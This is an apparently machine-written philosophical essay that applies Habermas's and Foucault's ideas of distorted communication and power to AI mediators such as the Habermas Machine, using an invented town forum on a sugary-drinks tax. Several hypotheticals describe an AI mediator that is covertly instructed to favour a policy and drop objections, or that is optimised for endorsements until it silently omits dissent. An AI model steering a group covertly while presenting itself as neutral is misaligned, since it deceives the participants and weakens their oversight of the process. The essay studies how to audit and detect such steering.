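# Power, framing and systematically distorted communication in AI-mediated deliberation

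## What AI mediators do and what undistorted communication would be

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before making a collective decision. In AI-mediated deliberation, a computer program handles part of that exchange. The program is now usually a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Theorists of democracy value deliberation because it can make a decision legitimate, but they worry about how power affects who sets the agenda, whose words count, and who goes along for lack of a real choice. Software that does some of a chairperson's work raises the same worry.

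Suppose five residents of a town discuss a food tax without ever meeting. An AI system asks them "Should we tax unhealthy foods and sugary drinks?" and each types a paragraph. One favours the tax to protect children's teeth. One runs a corner shop and opposes it. A third would accept it if the money went to school meals, a fourth thinks the poor would pay most of it, and the fifth has no strong view. The system summarises the replies. It then drafts a joint statement, such as "We support a tax on sugary drinks, provided the revenue pays for school meals", and asks all five whether they can sign it.

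The residents are invented, but much of the procedure is real. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write debate questions for people in Britain. They wrote 152 questions by hand and showed them to the model ten at a time to generate 3,500 new ones. They kept 2,922 of these after a manual check, including 25 about food taxes. Participants in groups of four or five wrote their opinions, a model turned the opinions into candidate statements, and participants rated each candidate on a seven-point agreement scale. In 40.8% of the rounds where a group began divided, the final system produced a candidate that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

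An AI mediator is an AI system that stands between participants and selects questions, summarises positions or drafts statements for them. One system may do all three, but each task can fail in a different way. The choice of question determines what can count as an answer, so a resident who thinks the real problem is low wages has no obvious place to say so. A summary can be judged by how accurately it reports what people wrote, while a common-ground statement, which a mediator drafts to win the whole group's endorsement, is judged by whether the group endorses it. Bakker and colleagues make this distinction, since they ground a consensus in the opinions of particular people who are trying to agree. All five residents could sign a statement that summarises their views poorly because it omits whatever would have stopped one of them from signing.

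*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) divides the field differently, into four uses of language models: summarising, aggregating opinion, representing individuals (generally by predicting their judgments) and facilitating discussion. It has no separate category for choosing the question, which is a reason to add one. Representation, in which the AI stands in for a person instead of mediating between people, is also part of statement drafting. The system of Bakker and colleagues chooses its statement by predicting how much each participant would agree with each draft.

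The systems come in a few main kinds. Statement-drafting systems, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, turn written opinions into a text for the group to endorse. Opinion-clustering systems, such as Polis, the best known, let people submit short statements and vote on one another's, then group the voters by how they voted. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which shows the structure of a disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which distils a single statement. According to *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), Polis groups voters using only the table of votes, with statistical methods that do not depend on language.

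Discussion facilitators join a live conversation, prompt people and keep the discussion going. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 68% of the AI facilitator's messages addressed a particular group member, often one who had been quiet, compared with 25% of human facilitators' messages. Groups with the AI also shared more facts. But the AI's messages averaged 79 words, while the humans' averaged nine. A facilitator that says this much helps frame the issue for the group, by selecting aspects of it and wording them so that some interpretations stand out more than others.

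### Why groups want a mediator

If a thousand residents each spoke about the food tax for three minutes, one round would take fifty hours, and no one would have replied to anyone else yet. Large groups can be split into small ones, but these need facilitators, and *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) notes that expert humans cost too much for this to scale. It also cites findings that language models tend to be intrusive and repetitive as facilitators, so they are not yet a good replacement. Someone must also read what people write. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which calls summarising and reporting "essential yet costly", collected 3,000 free-form opinions on just ten questions.

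Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, begin with a successful consultation in which patients, doctors and others affected helped to rewrite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Both practitioners and patient groups praised the outcome, but the process took twenty years. Tessler and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a trilemma between equality, inclusion and deliberation, an idea they take from the political scientist James Fishkin. A mass vote includes everyone and counts them equally but doesn't require anyone to think the issue through, while a carefully run citizens' forum gets only a few people to do so. The hope is that an AI mediator eases this trade-off. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, where human mediators needed several minutes, and no human could write one that took account of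 a thousand opinions.

That hope goes beyond the evidence, which comes from experiments with groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. A faster mediator also doesn't give participants more time, because, as *Habermolt* points out, they must still read, write and come back.

Another drawback of speed is that, in the procedure Tessler and colleagues describe, participants never deal with one another directly. This spares them social pressure and may make them franker, but it also means they learn about one another's reasons only from text that the mediator produced. If that text is skewed, they have no other source to check it against.

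### Communicative and strategic action

Calling an exchange distorted requires some idea of what an undistorted one would be. This field mostly borrows that idea from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes an objection in his early work that bears directly on mediators. He objected to theories of politics that treat people's preferences as fixed facts for leaders to choose between or add up, because such theories leave no room for argument to change anyone's mind.

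Habermas's mature theory classifies social action by its aim. In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an understanding that they could accept for reasons. In strategic action, a person acts on someone else to get a result, whether or not reasons convince that person. On the better of the definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* considers, people acting communicatively may pursue further goals too, provided that they seek understanding without reservation and reach those goals through it. The shopkeeper, who wants to stay in business, acts communicatively when he tells the others that the tax would close his shop and leaves them to judge how much that matters. He acts strategically when he threatens to stop sponsoring the football club or quotes a figure that he knows is false.

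The false figure works only because the others take him to be speaking honestly. Habermas concludes from such cases that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech. Most commentators think that his argument for this priority fails, the encyclopedia reports, and critics also reject his assumption that strategic actors must be selfish. They seem right about selfishness: a facilitator who quietly steers five residents towards a compromise for their own good is acting on them strategically as well. But the distinction does not need the priority claim, and several of the critics keep it. (The subtler case, in which people act strategically while believing that they seek understanding, is what Habermas calls systematically distorted communication.)

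An AI mediator probably does not have aims in the sense that the theory needs, but its designers do, and they gave it an objective. Bakker and colleagues' system generates 16 drafts and selects the one with the highest predicted agreement. A draft can win agreement by stating reasons that everyone accepts or merely by reading well. Bakker and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly why participants preferred the system's statements, and they raise the possibility that more confident or authoritative writers gain more influence over the text. We therefore cannot tell from a high rating alone whether the residents came to an understanding or were swayed by good writing. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) similarly cites evidence that users' satisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of their reasoning.

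### What a speaker vouches for

For Habermas, convincing someone differs from merely moving them because it relies on validity claims. These are the claims to truth, rightness or sincerity that a speaker makes in saying something and can be asked to defend. One statement from the food-tax discussion that makes such claims is "We should tax sugary drinks, because that would spare children a lot of tooth decay."

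The speaker claims it is true that the tax would reduce tooth decay, and a neighbour can reply that people will just buy sweets instead. She also claims that the proposal is right, because a government may properly use prices to change what families drink. Someone can accept every fact about teeth and still reject that claim. Finally, she claims to be sincere. If it turns out that she owns a bottled-water company and does not care about teeth, a hearer can object to her insincerity without disputing the facts about teeth. In making these claims, she implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons if asked. Agreement in Habermas's full sense means that the hearer accepts all three claims.

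It is doubtful that there are exactly three claims. One critic notes that people also reject remarks for their volume or style, and the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that only the claim to truth may be built into the meaning of what people say. The three are still useful for questioning a sentence, including one drafted by a model. Bakker and colleagues print an example in which three people gave opinions on speed limits and one of them wanted lower limits. The model's text begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." A claim to sincerity needs someone who believes the sentence, and nobody had yet vouched for that "we". The participants can do so only afterwards, by endorsing the text, and their endorsement counts only if they have had a fair chance to ask for the reasons and refuse.

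### The ideal speech situation

Habermas's early name for a discussion in which everyone has that chance is the ideal speech situation. All may speak and question, and only reasons carry weight. In 1983 he set out a sample of the rules, borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
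3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights.

Habermas claims that people who argue in earnest already presuppose these rules, even though no town meeting follows them. His test is the performative contradiction, in which the act of saying something conflicts with what the speaker says. The stock example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." A closer one would be "I convinced the shopkeeper by keeping the figures from him." The second half of that sentence contradicts the word "convinced", because the speaker only got him to agree.

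Habermas himself accepts that the test helps to identify the rules but does not prove them, and that no moral norms follow directly from the rules. Critics in the 1970s added that nobody can show any such list to be complete, so a discussion might follow every listed rule and still allow some form of oppression. If a mediator breaks a rule, that does not show that the food tax is a bad policy, but it does mean the town cannot justifiably say that the residents were convinced of it.

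Engineers tend to treat the ideal as a target. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) looks for AI tools that bring people closer to it, for example by lowering the language barriers that shut some of them out. This is a reasonable use of the ideal. To measure the quality of a discussion, political scientists can use the Discourse Quality Index, which grew out of Habermas's ethics and scores how well people justify their views, how respectfully they treat objections and whether they try to build agreement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied the index to 391 three-person groups. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot took no part in the group discussions that followed, so it was not a mediator. These participants'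 discussions scored higher than those of groups that had watched an irrelevant video (by 0.31 standard deviations, a modest effect) or had reflected alone in writing (by 0.27). A language model scored the discussions, and people checked a sample of the scores.

An index of this kind is based on transcripts, so it cannot reflect Li and colleagues' choice of the three policies before the discussion, which is normal in an experiment. The tools show a similar slant. *AI and Deliberation* reviews 171 articles found in mid-2022, before most work with large language models. It assigns 115 of them to rationality, meaning well-argued and well-organised discussion, and finds few that address equality. Yet Habermas's rules are mostly about equality, meaning who may speak and what they may question.

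### Two questions for any mediated discussion

A recurring question is whether power interferes with the reasons people give. A convener's choice of topic, a company's training objective or one resident's skill with words may decide which reasons reach the group and how much they count there, rather than the merits of those reasons. We can use Habermas's rules to look for this interference.

The other question is whether the participants could notice the interference and change it. This matters even if, as the French philosopher Michel Foucault held, no discourse is free of power and the answer to the first question is never a clear no. The two questions can have different answers. While collecting their data, Bakker and colleagues left up to two participants' opinions out of the material for some statements without telling them. The people left out agreed with the results less, by about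 half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The researchers could measure this effect because they knew whom they had omitted, but an omitted participant saw only a well-written statement that fitted her views a little badly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions of their preferences while they deliberate, so that they can correct the wrong ones. The mediator would still have much the same influence over the draft, but the shopkeeper could see and correct its mistakes about him.

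## How to tell systematic distortion from manipulation and error

Bakker and colleagues knowingly left some participants' opinions out of a draft. If officials did the same in a real town's discussion, anyone who found their notes could prove the omission. Habermas's idea of systematically distorted communication is meant for harder cases, in which the person who steers a discussion sincerely denies it and may have left no notes.

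Habermas distinguished manipulation from systematically distorted communication most sharply in a 1982 reply to critics, which the rhetoric scholar Alan Gross quotes. In manipulation, at least one participant deceives the others about not seeking understanding, while in systematically distorted communication, at least one participant deceives himself about it. Habermas hardly used the idea of systematically distorted communication in his later work, so Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, pieces it together from his whole career.

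Suppose a resident opposes the drinks tax because his brother bottles lemonade, but tells the group that he is worried about the poor. He is manipulating them if he knows this is a pretext. If he has talked himself into believing it, the communication is systematically distorted, although his words are the same. A resident who quotes a wrong figure in good faith is making an error. She is not acting strategically, and she will probably drop the figure when someone shows her the right one.

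### From the patient to the family

The idea of systematic distortion began in psychoanalysis. Habermas (1970), in *On systematically distorted communication*, treats the psychoanalyst as a student of language who interprets acts and remarks that at first seem senseless. Besides a good command of the language, the analyst needs a theory of how a remark became unintelligible, so understanding the remark depends on explaining it. Habermas calls the method "scenic understanding" because the analyst interprets the puzzling act as a replay of an earlier scene.

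In *Knowledge and Human Interests*, which Gross quotes at length, Habermas describes how a child in conflict with someone stronger escapes the conflict by keeping his motive out of words. The grammar of his speech stays intact, but part of its meaning becomes private, and a symptom replaces what he cannot say. For example, a man who learned as a boy never to be angry with his father might say "I'm just tired" whenever his boss criticises him. The sentence is ordinary English and he believes it, but neither he nor his colleagues can recognise the anger behind it. Micaloni, in *Bisogni repressi e deformazione del testo pubblico*, explains that Habermas saw psychoanalysis as the repair of damaged symbols, which lets the patient reflect on himself without inner censorship.

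In his 1974 essay "Reflections on Communicative Pathology", Habermas moved from one person's history to conversations within families. Barbara Fultner explains why he chose families in her introduction to the English translation (Habermas, 2001). People expect families to settle things by mutual understanding, but each member has different needs, and some have more power than others to meet them. Some conflicts threaten how the members see themselves, so they can neither fully suppress the conflict nor let it come into the open. They then produce a pseudo-consensus, which looks like agreement but lasts only while nobody tests it.

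Families can keep up an appearance of agreement by breaking off the conversation, pretending to return each other's feelings, contradicting themselves, or rewording a disagreement as an agreement. For example, a daughter says that she does not want to take over the family shop, and her father answers, "So we agree that you need a year off first." If she doesn't object, they can have a pleasant dinner. An AI mediator that drafts common-ground statements could reword disagreements in the same way for thousands of people at once.

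*Between Emancipation and Domination* (Susen, 2009) quotes Habermas's general condition for systematic distortion, which is that someone violates at least one of the validity claims to truth, rightness or sincerity, and the conversation continues as if everyone were still seeking understanding. Hearers normally ask for reasons when a claim is doubtful, but here they do not. Fultner excludes a poor command of the language, confusion about what kind of discussion is going on, and a switch to strategic action. All of these stop communicative action, whereas systematic distortion requires it to continue.

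She calls the cases in which speakers are unaware of the violation the strongest, which suggests that in weaker cases they are aware of it. The 1974 condition is therefore too loose to separate distortion from manipulation. A liar also violates the claim to sincerity, and the conversation continues if he lies well.

### Self-deception and structural violence

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), self-deception separates systematic distortion from manipulation. As Susen quotes it, the distorting party "is deceiving himself about the fact" that he is acting for success and only keeping up the appearance of communicative action. Susen adds that strategic action causes the trouble only when it is concealed. This is right, but it applies to both manipulation and systematic distortion, because the manipulator conceals his aim from other people and the self-deceived person conceals it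 from himself as well. To diagnose systematic distortion, we therefore have to show that someone was after a result and honestly believed they were not.

In an essay on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, Habermas explains why many people might deceive themselves in the same way at the same time. He writes that structural violence "blocks in an unnoticed fashion" the communication in which people form the convictions that make power seem legitimate, and that it does not look like violence. People then form illusions about themselves and their situation, which Habermas calls ideologies when they have the force of shared convictions.

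Suppose a bottling company owns a town's only newspaper. The editors know what the owner likes, so they avoid articles about children's teeth without being told to. Readers never see the argument that a drinks tax would protect children's teeth, and they come to think only cranks want one. When five of them later discuss the tax, they may be honest with one another and still never consider the best case for it.

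According to Gross, structural violence creates ideologies, which in turn create systematically distorted communication. The five readers are not pursuing a hidden aim of their own, although the bottling company may be. Gross allows for this by saying that self-deceived people believe they control an exchange when they have ceded control to someone else, such as a relative, a government or a special interest. This is broader than the earlier idea of acting strategically without knowing it, and some of his examples fit only the broader idea.

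### Gross's three cases

Gross compares Nazi language, which pervaded a whole society, with sexist language, which pervades one aspect of many societies, and drug promotion, which affects one segment of American society. He says such a comparison can refine a concept but cannot show how common the phenomenon is.

His Nazi example comes from the philologist Victor Klemperer, a rabbi's son who escaped from Dresden near the end of the war. On the way he befriended a pharmacist who opposed the war and resented Hitler's contempt for other nations because her grandmother was Lithuanian. When Klemperer suggested that the same argument might apply to the Jews, she replied that they were a somewhat different case, though she had never known any. Later, after an air raid, she burst out that it was a Jewish war after all. Gross takes her to have been sincere, but Goebbels and Rosenberg, who shaped her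 vocabulary, had deliberately changed how often people used familiar words and what value the words carried. People can therefore sincerely hold opinions that others produced through manipulation.

No propagandist like Goebbels seems to have created sexist language. In Gross's example, a male airline passenger asks a middle-aged flight attendant, "How about some more coffee, hon?" He may think the request appropriate, but she has good reason to find it derogatory. Gross traces such habits, rather speculatively, to the division of labour among hunter-gatherers. Whatever their origin, they show that distorted speech can survive without anyone having planned it. Gross adds that people can also use it knowingly, which makes it a tool of manipulation.

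Drug companies give doctors gifts and trips to promote their drugs. Gross writes that doctors who deceive themselves must be "convinced that they are not convinced". He cites a survey of residents, who are doctors in specialist training, in which 84% thought gifts affected other physicians and, he reports, 82% thought that they themselves were not affected.

The 82% is probably a mistake. *Of principles and pens* (2001), by Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, surveyed residents in one university's internal medicine programme and received replies from 105 of the 117 approached. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, gives the same 84% but says that 39% of the residents admitted an influence on their own prescribing, which leaves 61% who did not. The pattern still holds with the corrected figure, because at least 45% of the residents (84 + 61 − 100) must have thought that promotions influenced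 others without saying so of themselves.

An opinion survey cannot show which of these residents were wrong about themselves. Gross has better evidence in a 1992 study by Orlowski and Wateska of doctors who attended all-expenses-paid conferences in sunny places. The doctors prescribed more of the sponsoring company's drugs afterwards, but most were unaware of the change and denied that such enticements affected them. The study therefore provides both things needed to diagnose self-deception, a record of what people did and their sincere denial. A doctor who recommends the sponsor's drug without noticing this influence fits Habermas's definition fairly well, since his advice promotes a sale and he believes it is medical judgment. The pharmacist is harder to fit because it is unclear what result she wanted.

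Not every use of power over language is systematic distortion. Gross gives the example of trainee surgeons, who must master a technical vocabulary before they can join the profession and may do so without wondering why. This is an exercise of power, but the terms have a rationale that any novice can learn by asking. It is useful to check whether the same is true of an AI mediator, so that a resident who asks why it words things as it does can be given the reason.

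### Who may say that others deceive themselves

Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's friend and translator, argues that the comparison with psychoanalysis fails in politics. A patient suffers, and the suffering must last for the treatment to succeed. He resists the truth about himself and spends years working through that resistance, while projecting childhood fears and wishes onto the analyst. McCarthy finds no precise equivalent of any of this in a society. No society has sought treatment, and nobody has an obvious right to act as its analyst.

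Gross replies that a rough analogy is enough. He says the public can transfer its hopes and fears to leaders who, like a good analyst, have authority without being authoritarian. But people who have invested their hopes and fears in a leader are badly placed to judge whether he is authoritarian, as the Nazi case should remind us. Gross's narrower analogy is better. He says institutions resemble neuroses only in responding rigidly, as a neurotic repeats an action regardless of reality. We can check for this rigidity from outside, without psychoanalysing anyone, by seeing whether a mediator offers the same compromise whatever the residents write.

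The sociologist Nick Crossley, quoted on the Powerbase wiki page *On systematically distorted communication*, complains instead that Habermas never properly established the concept and left it too dependent on psychology. Habermas had said he wanted the form of psychoanalytic criticism without its content, but his 1970 article still portrays distortion as a mental disorder. Crossley would fill the gap with the work of Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who studied how upbringing and social position affect whose speech carries weight. On that kind of account, the shopkeeper need not have repressed anything; he may keep quiet because people like him have learned that other kinds of people run meetings. Crossley's objection is convincing against the 1970 article but weaker against the 1981 definition, which does not depend on childhood or illness, although it still uses the psychological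 term "self-deception".

*The Isolation of the Unconscious in Habermas's Thought* argues that Habermas was wrong to confine the unconscious to pathology, and that speech acts in general have an unconscious side as well as a conscious one. If this is true, most speakers are probably somewhat mistaken about their own motives, so self-deception alone cannot distinguish a distorted discussion from a normal one. We would also have to ask whom it benefits.

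A diagnosis of systematic distortion is also hard to rebut, because people who deny that they are deceiving themselves seem to confirm it. This makes the diagnosis tempting to use. Gross claims that people who argue against feminist language reform are defending the deliberate use of an instrument of oppression, "despite their disclaimers". In his conclusion, he describes scholars who apply Habermas's theory but never test it as victims of a form of systematically distorted communication. He may be right about some of these people, but an opponent of language reform might simply dislike rules about speech, and a scholar might have set out to answer a different question.

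Habermas himself limits what the diagnostician may claim. Once we accept that the people we study can criticise one another, he writes, "we lose our privileged position as observers". Susen (2010), in *Remarks on the Concept of Critique in Habermasian Thought*, quotes this to show that ordinary speakers have the capacity for critique too. A diagnosis of self-deception then becomes one more claim to truth, and the people it concerns may ask for the reasons. (Foucault avoids the problem differently, by studying how power works in a discussion without first sorting true beliefs from illusions.)

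Gross answers that critique needs only a minimal kind of rationality. Analysts work with whatever reason the patient still has, without claiming to reason better, and both sides need little more than basic logic, such as not contradicting themselves. The pharmacist already believed that she was worth no less for having a Lithuanian grandmother, and Klemperer only had to ask her to apply that principle consistently. Because people can also agree on something false, Gross adds a check from experience. For example, a doctor may come to feel that her prescriptions do not fit her professional ethics.

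Klemperer's appeal to consistency failed, however. Gross concludes that logic needs rhetoric, including appeals to compassion and character. He may well be right about what changes minds, but a critic who works on people's feelings to persuade them is close to acting on them strategically. The critic can avoid this only by leaving them free to examine the appeal afterwards and reject it. Minimal rationality at least rules out the worst sort of diagnosis, in which nothing the accused could say or show would count against it.

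### One draft with four explanations

We can return to the five residents and keep the text the same while changing how it came about. The shopkeeper wrote that the tax would close his shop. The AI mediator's draft reads "We support a tax on sugary drinks, provided the revenue pays for school meals", and does not mention shops. The town council runs the forum with software it bought from a company.

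**Open advocacy.** The council announces that it favours the tax and has set the system to argue for it. The draft is headed "The council's proposal". Everyone knows the council wants a particular result, so the shopkeeper can answer the draft as he would answer any campaigner. It may still be unfair that the council has a system to write for it and he does not. But nobody is deceiving anyone, and Habermas's condition of 1974 expressly excludes strategic action that people declare openly.

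**A hidden instruction.** The council tells the residents that the mediator is neutral, but an official has secretly instructed it to favour the tax and leave out objections from business. This is manipulation, because the official has deceived the residents rather than the residents deceiving themselves. He takes part in the discussion through the mediator's text, although he writes nothing in it himself.

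In the case of an **honest mistake**, the council has no preference. The software ignores everything after the first 200 words of each reply, and the shopkeeper first mentions his shop at word 230. He complains, a technician finds and removes the limit, and the next draft mentions shops. The fault had the same effect as the hidden instruction, but nobody was using it to get a result. The quick repair is good evidence of this, because people with something to protect usually find a reason to leave the fault in place.

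**A bias that everyone takes for neutrality.** Over several years the company has kept whichever version of its system won the most endorsements, and those versions tend to drop objections that would split a group. Nobody has given a secret instruction. The company's staff call the system neutral because it has no opinion about taxes. The officials agree because they have long regarded the tax as a detail and the drafts sound sensible to them. The residents notice only the moderate tone. Even the shopkeeper signs, and wonders whether he was being selfish.

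Only this last version can meet Habermas's definition, and only if the company's staff are deceiving themselves. They are pursuing endorsements that help to sell the software, while believing that they are helping residents to understand one another. If they have never had any reason to doubt this, they are merely mistaken, and their case is the honest mistake on a larger scale. But suppose that shopkeepers in six towns have complained, and that each time the staff put the complaint down to someone who dislikes compromise. The staff are then deceiving themselves, because they have explained away the evidence in a way that serves their interest in sales. This puts them in much the same position as the doctors who came back from the resort.

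One version can also turn into another. If the official who hid the instruction moves to another job and tells no one, his successors will repeat his lie by mistake, telling residents in good faith that the mediator is neutral. They may also be deceiving themselves, depending on how they respond to complaints.

Suppose the shopkeeper asks why his objection has disappeared. Under open advocacy, the council replies that it was making the case for the tax. The official with the hidden instruction has to lie, but an auditor who reads the system's instructions can catch him. The technician investigates and finds the word limit. Where everyone believes the steered system is neutral, the shopkeeper is sincerely assured that it is fair and told how many people endorsed the draft. That number comes from the process he is questioning, so it cannot show whether the process is fair. He needs outside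 evidence, such as what the system writes when a dentist raises the same objection, or experiments that test for influence people do not notice.

### Whether the model could be the one deceived

The aims and self-deception discussed so far have been people's. But a language model writes the drafts, so the model itself might be the participant who acts strategically while believing that it seeks understanding. Monti (2024) gives reasons to doubt this in *AI Enters Public Discourse*. He argues that language models are authors, because they produce new text that can help people understand one another, but that they are not communicative agents. He calls their communicative competence "structurally derivative".

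Monti goes through the validity claims to show why. A model's claims to truth come from the texts it learned from, because it has no experience of the world to check them against. Claims to rightness depend on relations between people who share a social world as equals, and a model has no such relations. We judge sincerity by comparing what people say with how they act, and a model has no known inner states for its words to express. Monti wrote when GPT-4 was current. He expected later models to deal with the world more directly, but he doubted that this would give them the kind of life with others that Habermas has in mind.

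If Monti is right, a model cannot deceive itself, because it has no beliefs about its own aims. A mediator's statement "I am neutral" is then neither sincere nor insincere, but it may still be false, and residents may still rely on it.

Monti compares models to animals, which, on Habermas's view, take part in human life but cannot answer for what they do, so people must bear the responsibility. He says those who bring a model's text into a discussion must disclose that a model wrote it and who introduced it, and must be ready to answer challenges to its claims. In formal political procedures he wants disclosure to go further, since citizens are supposed to make their own laws. The company's owners, the developers, the users and those who pass the text on share the responsibility, and none of them is responsible for a sentence as if they had written it alone.

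Self-deception is harder to find when decisions and evidence are divided among several people. One engineer chooses endorsements as the measure of success, a colleague in sales reads the complaints, and a council official picks the topic. Each may know too little to be deceiving themselves, even if the company as a whole has all the evidence it needs. Habermas's definition requires at least one self-deceived participant, and there may not be one.

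The residents may also be deceiving themselves. The one who wants the tax for the sake of children's teeth has a motive not to wonder why the shops are no longer mentioned. If she presses the others to sign "what we all agree on", she may be pursuing her own result while believing that the group arrived at it together. But most residents will simply have trusted what the council told them about the mediator, so they are mistaken rather than acting strategically.

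Adopting Habermas's 1974 condition instead would widen the concept, because it requires only that a validity claim is violated and the conversation continues anyway. The draft's "we", which nobody in the group has yet vouched for, might then qualify. But a lie would qualify too, so the concept would no longer distinguish the hidden instruction from the steer that everyone takes for neutrality. That distinction matters because the remedies differ. The council should discipline an official who hid an instruction, whereas people who believe they are neutral first need someone to show them what they have missed.

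Gross's remark about ceding control to special interests is a better starting point. We could call a discussion distorted in a wider sense if the mediator regularly steers it in a direction that serves someone's interest, the participants believe the mediator is neutral, and their ordinary questions do not reveal the steering. This definition does not require self-deception, so an investigator does not have to guess what anyone is thinking. But the wider concept no longer explains why people cling to a belief after seeing the evidence against it, which was the reason for bringing in psychoanalysis. An auditor who has only the mediator's inputs and drafts, and the residents' reactions to them, can therefore establish at most distortion in the wider sense. To show that the company's staff were deceiving themselves, she would also need to see what they did with the complaints.

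## How to examine a discussion if power can never be removed

An auditor who looks for distortion in the drinks-tax forum compares it with a discussion in which people are swayed only by reasons. Foucault did not believe such a discussion was possible. In a January 1984 interview, he said that no society could exist without relations of power, and he dismissed the idea of dissolving them in "a perfectly transparent communication" as a utopia. He wanted law, techniques of management and a personal ethics that would let people play their games of power with "a minimum of domination". *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) quotes the interview at length and reads Foucault's whole career in light of it.

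Freyenhagen takes the utopia to be Habermas's. If so, Foucault was a little unfair, since Habermas does not expect any real discussion to reach his ideal. But the interview still raises a practical problem for the auditor. If every discussion contains power, finding it in one forum does not show that the forum is bad, so she needs another way to tell a tolerable forum from a bad one.

### Which speech gets a serious hearing

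Foucault's earlier work suggests a place to start. His 1970 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, "The Order of Discourse" (also translated as *The Discourse on Language*), describes how a society limits what people can say and still be taken seriously. Some limits are prohibitions on topics or speakers. Another is the division between reason and madness. Foucault says that in the Middle Ages a madman's words were worthless as evidence and could not validate a contract. A further limit depends on what a period recognises as a possible truth. Gregor Mendel was right about heredity, but his methods were so foreign to the biology of his time that biologists could not treat his claims as possible truths.

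In the residents' forum, the shopkeeper might write about his father, who opened the shop, and about the children who come in after school. A dentist writes that the tax would prevent a certain number of fillings. If the mediator keeps the number but drops the story as background, it has failed to treat the story as a reason, even though it hasn't contradicted the shopkeeper or forbidden him to speak. Habermas's rules let everyone express their attitudes, desires and needs, so the auditor would catch this case by applying them if she thought to look for it. Foucault gives her a motive to look. He says people fight over speech itself as well as by means of it, so the power to decide what counts as a reason is worth having.

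Expert knowledge raises the same problem. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) discusses people who opposed the power of psychiatry over the mentally ill and of medicine over the population. They objected more to medicine's uncontrolled power over people's bodies than to doctors making money. They also objected to the privileges and secrecy that came with expertise. Foucault says they were questioning how knowledge circulates and how it is related to power, not rejecting all verified truth.

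In *Reflections on phronetic social science*, Clegg, Flyvbjerg and Haugaard debate how far to follow Foucault. Mark Haugaard, who studies power, explains the danger Foucault saw: once experts have certified some social knowledge as true, people stop contesting it and treat it as part of the natural order. A mediator's draft can easily acquire this status. If the council announces that "the system has found the town's common ground", residents may take the draft for a discovery, like the result of a blood test, when it may be only one of several drafts the system wrote.

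### Power that leaves people free to refuse

In his late work, Foucault defines a power relation as one in which some people try to direct the actions of others who could act otherwise. A guard who drags a prisoner across a yard is using force on a body. If he instead says that prisoners who walk in line will eat first, he is exercising power, because they can still refuse.

Power in this sense often works without threats, by tempting people or by making something easier or harder to do. Foucault revives the sixteenth-century meaning of "government", which included governing children, families, souls and the sick, and uses it for any attempt to structure what others can do. By that definition, the council governs the residents' discussion when it gives them a 200-word box and a Friday deadline, even if it tells no lies and blocks no particular argument.

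Consent does not remove a power relation either. Foucault says that people may agree to one beforehand and go on agreeing, but the relation does not consist in their agreement. So even if all five residents sign the draft willingly, the process may still have directed them towards it.

Even if power is always present in a discussion, arguments are more than a way of exercising it. Foucault distinguishes power relations from communication, although he thinks that they always overlap and that communicating is always a way of acting on someone. In a school, lessons, questions and answers are communication, while supervision, rewards and punishments direct what pupils do. A pupil can still learn algebra there. Similarly, a resident can learn something from a mediator's summary even when someone else designed the process.

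Foucault directs his criticism at domination, a power relation so fixed that those subject to it can hardly change or reverse it. In the 1984 interview, he says that exercising power over someone in an open game, where things could be reversed, is "not an evil". His example of domination is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could be unfaithful, get money out of her husband or refuse him sex, but these were tricks that never reversed the situation. Freyenhagen contrasts this with a professor and a student today. The professor has more power, but the student can ignore instructions, contest a mark or make a complaint. Students also assess the teaching, which may affect the professor's chances of promotion.

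Foucault wavered between treating domination as separate from power and treating it as the far end of a scale. Freyenhagen finds support for both views and chooses the scale as the more coherent. He gives it two dimensions: how freely people can resist or act otherwise, and whether they can exchange roles. A relationship can allow much of the first and little of the second. A wife today can leave a marriage far more easily than a wife in 1850 could, even if the roles inside many marriages have changed less. Likewise, a forum may let residents leave whenever they like but never let them run anything.

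Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from effects of domination, a distinction he believes earlier readers missed. In a state of domination, people's beliefs make little difference. A man in chains cannot leave, whatever he believes. Effects of domination depend on people treating an arrangement as unchangeable, because their acceptance helps keep it in place. For example, the residents might assume that the council cannot change its software when one letter to the clerk would be enough to get it changed. If a resident writes the letter and gets the change, she has found an effect of domination. If the clerk has no authority and the supplier never replies, the arrangement is closer to a state of domination, and telling residents about their options will not help them.

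### The charge of hidden norms

Habermas devoted two chapters of *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* to Foucault. He objects, among other things, that Foucault commits a performative contradiction, because a critic who argues that reason merely masks power has to use reason to do so. Thomas Biebricher argues in *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche* (2005) that Habermas found this dilemma in Nietzsche, assumed that Foucault had inherited it, and took Foucault to be attempting a kind of super-science that would reach true objectivity.

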